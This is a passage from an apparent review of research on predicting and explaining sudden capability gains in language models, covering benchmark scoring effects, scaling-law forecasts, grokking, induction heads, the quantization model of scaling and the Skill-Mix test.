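However, once loss falls below 2.2, scores rise gradually from chance, so the finding supports the claim that some abilities are absent above a certain loss more than the claim that they appear sharply. Other developers cannot use the 2.2 figure, because loss depends on the tokeniser and the text. Du and colleagues found the threshold by training past it, and they warn that larger models may not have any further thresholds.

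### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

Pretraining loss is an average over all text, so it can fall without affecting a particular test question. But even a perfect forecast of the probability of the right answer would leave a difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces it through the scoring of multiple-choice tests.

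Scoring starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer among all the tokens it could write. The test program then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Finally it awards the point if the right option has the largest share. The outcome therefore depends on the wrong options too. Here is an invented case with two options:

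| Model | Right option | Wrong option | Right option's share | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 67% | Yes |
| Medium | 4% | 5% | 44% | No |
| Large | 8% | 4% | 67% | Yes |

The probability of the right answer doubles at each step, so the loss on it falls by one bit each time, but the score goes from right to wrong and back. For example, a model that learns that the answer to a question is an Australian city could raise the probability of Sydney along with that of Canberra, the correct answer. The loss on the correct text does not measure the probability of Sydney.

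Schaeffer and colleagues used five model families and twelve benchmarks to measure how much each step in computing a score weakens its correlation with training compute. They calculated the correlation separately for every question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead didn't restore it, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

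That result complicates the advice to replace harsh metrics with continuous ones, which Schaeffer had done much to popularise the year before. A continuous score may produce a smoother curve that is still hard to extrapolate. The problem is worst for single questions, because some of the fluctuation cancels over a whole test. Schaeffer and colleagues cite another team that found clearer trends by averaging across dozens of benchmarks. They also suggest that researchers might learn to forecast the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options.

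### Forecasting when a task leaves chance

None of this helps if all the available models still score at chance. Snell and colleagues address this case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, the 2024 paper whose results on MMLU and common sense came up earlier. They take small models that score at chance when given a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tune them, which means continuing to adjust their parameters by training on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a smaller scale than prompted ones, and the more examples they train on, the smaller that scale is. The researchers fit a curve to how this threshold changes with the number of examples, then extend it back to the few examples that fit in a prompt to predict the scale at which models should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

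The method gets information from models that still score at chance when prompted. If a little fine-tuning lifts such a model above chance, the model was presumably already close to having the ability. But the method predicts only a short way ahead. Even the best case, the 4.3-fold gap in compute on MMLU, covers less than two-fifths of the distance (on a logarithmic axis) between the two largest Gopher models, where the jump of 2022 took place. The warning therefore comes rather late for a developer whose next model will use ten or a hundred times the compute.

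### Forecasts with known errors

Forecasts are much better once models score above the floor on a task. In an early published success, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Performance on individual problems sometimes worsened with scale, even though the average improved smoothly.

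Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, wanted to forecast ordinary accuracy directly. Others had usually gone in two stages, from compute to some kind of loss and from loss to accuracy, and the errors of the two stages compound. The Apple team ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They chose the formula because it matched the data, but it has the same shape as the exact-match formula of the previous section, with compute in place of parameters and the length of the answer folded into A. With α at 0.2, a score of 1% becomes 5%, 16%, 31% and 48% after successive tenfold increases in compute. Anyone watching the first two or three results would probably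 call that a jump.

The researchers then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model used in the fit. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K. Small errors matter more when scores are low. On LBPP, a programming test, an error of only 1.5 points was 13% of the score.

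This is good evidence that accuracy can follow a smooth law over a moderate range. It bears less directly on emergence than it seems to, because the researchers excluded every run that scored within 5 points of chance, since such results vary too much to be useful. The formula can therefore predict how fast an ability will grow once it has appeared, but predicting when it will first appear is left to methods like Snell's.

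Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied existing models rather than training new ones under controlled conditions. They collected the scores of some 5,000 models and tested about 2,000 more to find how high a score developers had achieved with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks they drew a "capability boundary", a line that 98% of models fall below. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute fitted the boundary well. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems.

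To test whether the lines would hold for later models, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is loose, because even a line that is much too high, with 100% of models below it, misses by only 2 points. A 2-point miss in the other direction means that 4% of models beat the line, twice as many as intended. A flat line that ignored compute missed by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The check covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so larger models might behave differently.

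On the mathematics benchmark, however, new models kept exceeding the old boundary at the same pretraining compute, so forecasts based on compute alone would have been too low each time. Zhang and colleagues expect this to happen again whenever developers find a new kind of training recipe.

### The abilities OpenAI tied to its loss figures

In a November 2026 essay, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, interpreted loss much more boldly. He argues that most of the methods developers add to a model are ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a huge body of text. The essay came with the loss figures on OpenAI's own code discussed earlier, which cover the company's base models (models after pretraining but before any further training) from GPT-3.5 onwards.

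Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI had held this code out of training and that the figures use natural logarithms. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (Yang, 2026), Pachocki linked abilities to points along the curve. The middle column below shows each loss as the average probability of the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Correct token, geometric average | Ability that Pachocki ties to it |
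|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective chain-of-thought reasoning, which led to OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to one long-open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50% to 51% | New abilities, as yet unknown, for which no tests exist |

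These figures are not comparable with the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, since both the text and the tokens differ.

Nothing in the middle column marks 0.8 as special, but small differences in loss add up over many tokens. As the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the probability of a typical hundred-token stretch of the test code rises by a factor of e²³, or about ten billion. As with exact-match scoring, this compounding gives a reason why abilities that depend on long correct answers might appear within a narrow band of loss, but not why mathematics should appear at one value and conversation at another.

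OpenAI measured the losses, but Pachocki filled in the abilities in the right-hand column afterwards, by recalling what the models of each period could do. Any list of achievements in order of date would line up with a quantity that mostly fell over the same years. The table would be a forecast if someone had written the right-hand column first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about the dangers of AI long before language models, complained in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which ability would turn up at which loss. Outsiders could hardly have done so with this measure of loss, which OpenAI had kept private. Pachocki had access to it, but the entry for 0.68 to 0.70 still names no ability.

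The curve also fits the labels poorly over one long stretch. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Reasoning models arrived in that interval, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5. Yang reports that Pachocki concedes that methods such as chain-of-thought training improve what a model can do without lowering its loss. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier. The models below 0.8 had newer post-training as well as lower loss, so the table can't show which of the two produced their mathematical ability.

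The flat stretch is also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new tokeniser cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens, and an uncorrected loss of 0.91 per token would rise to 1.01 even if the model predicted the code equally well. This could hide a real improvement on the graph. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

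Even with perfect measurements, nobody would know how much a further fall in loss would matter. Some code is unpredictable for any model, so loss must have a floor, and Pachocki acknowledges that its height is unknown. If the floor were at 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the loss that a model could still avoid. If it were at 0.30, the same step would remove about a sixth. Pachocki thinks that small reductions near the floor could bring very large gains in intelligence. That may be right, but it would make a straight line through the loss figures a poor guide to abilities near the floor, where people would most want to predict them.

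Raschka still finds it fascinating how well the figures match people's impressions of the models in real use. The essay probably establishes no more than this loose agreement. Du and colleagues found under far stricter conditions that better prediction tends to go with greater ability, but no one has yet used OpenAI's curve to predict a specific ability before it appeared.

### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

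Seven months before the essay, Anthropic had restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its ability to hack. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model specifically to hack, and that the skill was a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and working autonomously. That is how one would expect abilities in general to arise if Pachocki's argument is right.

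Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws.

Someone who had extended the trend would have predicted the direction correctly but expected this hacking ability around November 2026, seven months after it appeared. That is a modest surprise. The early arrival was bad enough for the people who had to patch the software, but the estimate gives no reason to think that hacking of this quality departed from the trend altogether.

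The exact-match arithmetic may explain the difference between finding and exploiting flaws. A working exploit often needs a long series of correct steps, while a model can report a suspected flaw after getting much less right. Testing this explanation would require success rates for each step, from Mythos Preview and the models before it. Those rates would not show how much of the improvement came from size, because developers now also work on programming, reasoning and autonomy in post-training.

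## Sudden changes inside a network during training

Even a perfect forecast of a model's scores would not show how the model reaches its answers. To find out whether a network has switched to a new mechanism, researchers have mostly saved copies of it at different points in training and compared their internals. The best understood example is a network small enough for researchers to work out its whole method.

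### Memorising first, generalising much later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which the count returns to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 is 3. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the remaining entries.

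In the best-known run, the network trained on half the entries in a division table and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to do as well there. At step 50,000, it would have appeared to have memorised the training entries without learning to divide. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

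The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, the researchers trained networks on 25% to 30% of the table. Each percentage point they removed lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%, so removing five would make it five to eight times as long. When networks trained on larger shares of a table, their scores on seen and unseen entries rose closer together in time.

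Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network turned out to add by rotation. To add a and b, it goes through three stages for each of five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), with w standing for 2πk/113:

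1. It converts a and b into positions on a circle, given by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them with the identities taught in school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). It then adds up the results for the five frequencies and favours the c with the highest total.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five frequencies have equal weight, that wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

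To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Waves at these five frequencies also account for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output values (113 possible answers for each sum). Krakauer and colleagues require this kind of short description before they call something emergent. The network had acquired a new mechanism, because early in training it memorised its sums and did not use these frequencies.

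### The slow change behind the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for it in earlier copies of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily as a mechanism forms, before the behaviour it supports appears. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the network would do by rotation alone. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the network's error on the training sums. If it rises, the network has come to depend on rotation even for sums it had memorised.

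| Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | The network memorises and does not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, as rotation gradually takes over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | The remains of the memorised solution disappear |

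During the 8,000 epochs in the middle row, neither ordinary loss curve moved, but the network was replacing memorised sums with a method of adding that uses rotations. Its score on unseen sums jumped only afterwards. On an unseen sum, the memorised part of the network gives arbitrary support to wrong answers, so the network is reliably right only once the rotation part outweighs it. The score can therefore change suddenly even though both parts change gradually.

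Nanda and colleagues attribute the replacement to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training. The rotation method solves the task with smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. However, weight decay can't be the only cause, because Power and colleagues switched it off for their division run.

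The delay in grokking is weak evidence of a new mechanism. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, made networks grok on images, language and molecules, and eliminated grokking on arithmetic tasks. They trace the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the parameters. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which computes a weighted sum throughout training and has no other method to switch to. For modular addition, the evidence for a new mechanism comes from examining the network's internal computations.

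Progress measures have a drawback as forecasts. Computing the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 required knowing which five frequencies the finished network would use, and Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all demonstrations of internal warning signs work backwards from a finished network in this way, and no study has shown that the numerical findings on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining, where models train on far more data and make fewer passes over it.

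### Induction heads

However, language models go through at least one abrupt internal change that researchers can tie to a known mechanism. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training to see when the change happens. The mechanism consists of two attention heads, which are components that let a model fetch information from earlier tokens while it works on the current one.

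Suppose a model reads the surname "Marlowe" as two tokens, "Mar" and "lowe". The name has occurred once in a story, and now "Mar" comes up again. A head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the one before it, so the first "lowe" is marked as following "Mar". The induction head, in a later layer, uses this mark to find the token that followed "Mar" and raises the probability that "lowe" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, and the researchers identified induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens.

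Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in general by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15, in natural logarithms. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. At that level, the model gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th (a geometric average). Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also has a bump there, where the loss falls visibly faster than just before or after. Because the curve averages over all text, many predictions must have changed at once to produce the bump.

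Some predictions got worse after the change. In a passage where "Mrs" had twice come before the same surname, models that had been through the change were worse at predicting a different surname the third time. A mechanism that copies earlier sequences would be expected to cause such errors.

The researchers altered models to test whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, since the two appearing at the same time does not prove it. An ordinary one-layer transformer never forms induction heads, because the second head needs the output of the first, and it never shows much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could match against the previous token, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and two-layer models acquired it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed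 almost all in-context learning.

The evidence is weaker for the larger models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers did not switch off heads in these models, and they had only about 15 saved copies of each, roughly one per doubling of the number of training steps. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans one doubling, so the copies can't show how abrupt the change was. Olsson and colleagues also concede that the models may have learned then to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms.

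In-context learning can rise abruptly even when no single attention head changes abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like and their contributions added up to a sharp overall transition. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads form later when training contexts are longer.

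### Changes that an average hides

Most new skills are too narrow to leave a bump in the loss. If a skill cuts the loss by 6 bits on one token in ten thousand, the average falls by only 0.0006 bits. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes without deciding beforehand which skills to test. They split up the loss by example and by the direction in which the parameters moved:

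change in loss on x ≈ Σ (b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ)

Here x is one example, Δθ is the change in the parameters between two saved copies of the network, ∇L(x) is the slope of the loss on x, and the sum runs over a set of directions b. Each term estimates how much the parameters' movement along one direction changed the loss on x. The full method, called POLCA, also corrects for curvature and then groups examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

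The researchers first applied POLCA to a network of 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping answer digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens, but at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, one group reached 97%. The network thus learned to carry at its own time in training, which the ordinary curves had obscured. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as the use of "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

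The 97% is the best result from many directions, so POLCA had more chances than the ordinary curves to score well by luck. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because one of the first two directions already gave a group with 90% carries. The evidence of suddenness is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 36% of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. However, they date a breakthrough to the point where a curve speeds up most, and every curve has such a point, however gently it bends. The 36% therefore shows that learning continued while the average loss was flat, but only the curves themselves show that some of it was abrupt.

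In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) analysed the text that a small model wrote during training. They trained a network of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, in five runs of 600 epochs that differed only in their random seeds. They had each saved copy write 30,000 characters and compared its words with the vocabulary of the plays. Around epochs 230 to 250, the trends in several measures changed at the same time, while the loss curves remained smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the number of different misspelt words peaked and then fell sharply.

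None of these measures depends on an all-or-nothing test score, so the usual objection about metrics does not apply. But they are less independent of one another than they seem, because two of them come from counting correct and incorrect words in blocks of 21. Hong and Hong divide the variance of each count by its mean and find that the ratio falls from about 1 for correct words and rises towards 1 for incorrect ones, which they take as a sign of reorganisation. But if each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones, so any rise in q, even a slow one, produces the same pattern.

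The shift from fragments to whole words was still fairly quick, but it was not confined to 20 epochs, since the correct vocabulary grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400. Hong and Hong did not examine the network's internals, so a new mechanism is only one possible explanation.

### Models that switch back and forth

A mechanism that has formed in a network may not continue to determine its output. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests on saved copies of four openly documented language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose correct answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction.

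The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues saw similar swings in tests of whether models copy repeated answers, fall for trick questions or mistake plausible statements for true ones. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly throughout.

Wen and colleagues found the swings both in the score, which records only which of two candidate answers is more probable, and in the difference between the two probabilities. This suggests that the scoring isn't just exaggerating a small change. Random jolts from single training steps don't explain the swings either, because one further step hardly changed the answers, even with a large adjustment to the parameters. Averaging the parameters of five successive copies reduced the swings but did not remove them.

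Wen and colleagues conclude that models switch between distinct algorithms, which different circuits carry out. They suggest that induction heads may do some of the copying. If so, a mechanism that greatly improves prediction early in training causes mistakes later. But they infer the circuits from the models' answers. Since OLMo 3 recovered within 20 billion tokens, about 1% of its training up to then, it probably never lost the ability to subtract. The balance between two existing procedures seems to have shifted and then shifted back, which would be a sudden change in behaviour without any new mechanism.

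If so, the training data should influence which procedure dominates. In a preliminary experiment, Wen and colleagues continued training one saved copy of a model on text chosen to favour either copying or generalising. Its answers settled in the chosen direction, while those of a copy trained on randomly chosen text kept swinging. The switching is also rather specific to each test, and does not make the model more or less intelligent in general. The correlation between a model's ups and downs on two collections of film reviews was only 0.43, and between judging sentiment and sorting texts by topic it was below 0.1.

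### From training time to size

All these changes took place in networks of fixed size. If a network lacks a circuit after 2 billion tokens and has it after 5 billion, this does not show that a smaller network would never acquire it.

Changes during training can look like effects of size. Suppose that networks of every size eventually form some circuit, but larger ones need less text to do so. If developers train all sizes on the same amount of text, they may find the circuit only in the larger models, and a graph of final scores against size will show a jump. In this case a smaller model could gain the ability with more training, unless its loss would level off too soon. Baherwani and colleagues did find that larger models made their jumps earlier on average.

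Induction heads show no such effect over most of the range tested. Olsson and colleagues saw the same transition at about the same point in training in models with 13 million and 13 billion parameters, and in-context learning improved by about the same amount. The thousandfold increase in size may have changed what the heads could work on. In the largest model, some also matched words across English, French and German, or recognised categories such as "a month followed by an animal". But Olsson and colleagues did not report a matching search in the smallest models.

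To extend the result to network size, researchers would have to train networks of several sizes with the same recipe and find a mechanism in the larger ones. They would then have to show that switching it off lowers the score, and that the smaller networks do not form it even with much longer training.

The comparison between one and two layers comes closest to this. An induction head needs information from an earlier layer, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form one however long it trains. Induction is therefore an out-of-reach ability for it in the strict sense. But the model lacks depth, not parameters, and a small design change supplied what was missing. The threshold is also only two layers, far fewer than in any language model in practical use.

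*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) offers tentative evidence from models of more realistic sizes. The researchers gave the models sequences of made-up tokens with a hidden structure, then switched off every induction head they had identified. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. The largest model may have had a second way to do the task, or the search may have missed some of its induction heads, and results from three model sizes on one artificial task aren't enough to tell which.

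In one test from a broader comparison, Wen and colleagues showed models film reviews with the labels reversed, so that praise counted as negative, and asked them to label a new review the same way. On one of the two review collections, the smaller models always scored below 50% and kept to the usual meaning of the labels, while the larger ones often followed the reversed rule. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general circuits compete for limited capacity, and that a larger network has more capacity for both. If so, size affects which mechanism a model uses. The larger models still switched back and forth, but on harder tasks.

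## How many small jumps add up to a smooth curve

Networks acquire some circuits abruptly, yet their pretraining loss falls along a smooth power law as they grow. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the smooth curve consists of a huge number of jumps, each too small to see in the average.

### Skills learned whole, most useful first

Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a way of adding numbers. It has either learned a piece or it hasn't. Some pieces help with more predictions than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, so a larger network simply gets further down the same list. They also assume that the share of predictions that need the k-th skill follows a power law:

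pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose that lacking a skill adds the same amount to the loss every time a prediction needs it. A network with the first n skills then pays only for the ones after n, and the loss it could still avoid is proportional to their combined frequency:

Σ k^−(α+1), summed over all k > n, ≈ n^−α / α

The avoidable loss therefore falls as n^−α. Take α = 1, and let each missing skill cost 1 bit whenever a prediction needs it:

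| n | Predictions that need the n-th skill | Avoidable loss after n skills (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.00061 |

Learning ten times as many skills cuts the loss to about a tenth. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the loss by a whole bit on the few tokens that need it, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.00006 bits.

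If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters holds a number of skills proportional to N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^(−α). If learning a skill takes some minimum number of examples, rare skills require disproportionately more text, and the loss falls with the amount of data, D, as D^(−α/(α+1)).

The quantization model links two exponents that researchers measure separately, so it can be checked. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, which Arora and Goyal (2023) use in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. (These are larger than the 0.08 used earlier because the fit first subtracts the loss that no model could avoid.) From 0.34, the quantization model gives 0.25 for data, which is close but too low. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model also usually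 underestimates the exponent for training steps.

### Looking for the pieces

Michaud and colleagues first built data that meets their assumptions. Each example had 100 bits and a label for one of 500 tasks. Each task was to tell whether the sum of a different set of three bits was odd or even. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Average loss fell along power laws as the researchers increased network width, the number of examples or training time. On a single task, networks failed below a certain scale and succeeded above it, and they mostly learned common tasks before rare ones. So the mechanism can work, at least in data built with the right structure.

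The pattern is less clear in language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a series of open language models, at sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most predictions draw on many skills, each learned at a different size. That may be so, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any gradual curve could be the sum of many small steps. They acknowledge that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

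To find individual skills, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. In one group, for example, each token continued a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with rank at a slope of about −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. The scaling exponent measured for Pythia, 0.083, implies a slope of −1.08, which is within that uncertainty. But the Chinchilla exponent would imply −1.34, which fits just as well, so the measurement is too rough to support the theory much.

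*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from real text. It tracks the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and fits an S-shaped curve to each token's loss. The midpoint of the curve is the token's learning time. Lined up by learning time, the drops had much the same shape. The number of tokens learned at each stage fell off roughly as a power law. The shared shape and the learning times were enough to reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve, whether training steps, data or model size varied.

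Part of this success comes from the method. Every S-shaped curve has a midpoint, however gentle its slope, and if the fits are good, adding them up must reproduce the average. The fact that a single shape was enough is more informative, because it means the power law comes mostly from when tokens are learned and hardly at all from how they are learned. Each drop need not be the arrival of one indivisible skill. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which extends the quantization model, suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

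### Tasks that need several skills

In the quantization model, a network cannot learn a skill that is too rare in its training data, but it could still do something new by combining skills it has. If a task needs k skills, and the network has mastered each independently with probability q, it succeeds with probability q^k. This is the same arithmetic as for exact-match scoring, with skills in place of tokens. Success on combined tasks therefore lags behind success on single skills and then rises steeply, even when the answer is one token long.

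In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) observed this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The researchers trained a model on large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property, then requested the other four. Around the 20th pass through the data, the model began to draw the three that were one change away from a training image. The small blue triangle, which was two changes away, appeared suddenly around the 40th pass.

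Okawa and colleagues scored an image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Adding the probabilities would have shown smooth progress, but the jump is hardly an artefact of multiplying them, since an image with the right shape and size but the wrong colour is still wrong. The model had learned shape and size well before colour, so the late jump came more from learning colour than from three half-learned skills improving together.

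They also give a formula for the general case. If a network has probability p of learning each of n skills at every step, it has all of them after t steps with probability

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p, the chance of learning a missing skill at each step, is 5%, the chance of having a given skill passes one half after 14 steps. The chance of having all the skills in a combination passes one half after 40 steps for five skills and after only 97 for a hundred. Since even a modest list of skills has an enormous number of combinations, many new abilities could arrive in a fairly short time.

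But the networks did not always combine what they had learned. When the researchers chose training images that differed in several properties at once, the model drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles, and further training on the missing combinations did not fix this. In a test on photographs of faces, abilities mostly appeared in the expected order, with an exception that the researchers attributed to an imbalance between the sexes in the data. These results concern training time and data, and the researchers did not test whether a larger network would combine properties that a smaller one could not.

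### Guarantees for unseen combinations

Arora and Goyal connect the combination of skills to scale. They treat understanding a passage as applying k skills drawn at random from a long list, and assume that a model's rate of wrong answers about passages closely tracks its avoidable loss. If the model fails on a small share of passages, most skills must have a fairly low failure rate, because each passage mixes skills at random and the failures cannot all be concentrated in a large group of skills.

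For pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join passages two at a time and count a joined passage as a failure if the model fails on either half. This at most doubles the failure rate. Halving the avoidable loss through scaling offsets the doubling, so the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs. Under the Chinchilla law, halving the avoidable loss takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Another tenfold increase in both extends the guarantee to sets of four skills, and another extends it to sets of eight.

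10,000 skills can form about 400 trillion sets of four, too many for a training corpus to contain. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must therefore handle many that were absent from its training text. But much of this conclusion is built into the theory's assumptions. If passages are random mixtures of skills, most held-out passages contain combinations missing from the training text, so the assumption that held-out loss keeps falling already includes success on new combinations. Arora and Goyal show how much follows from the scaling law, but they don't explain how a network handles new combinations. Real text also mixes skills less freely than the theory requires.

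*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turns the idea into a test. The model gets one of 100 topics, such as sewing, and a random set drawn from 101 skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring. It has to write a few sentences on the topic that show every skill in the set. GPT-4 marked all the answers, including its own. The table gives the share of combinations for which at least one of a model's three attempts earned full marks.

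| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

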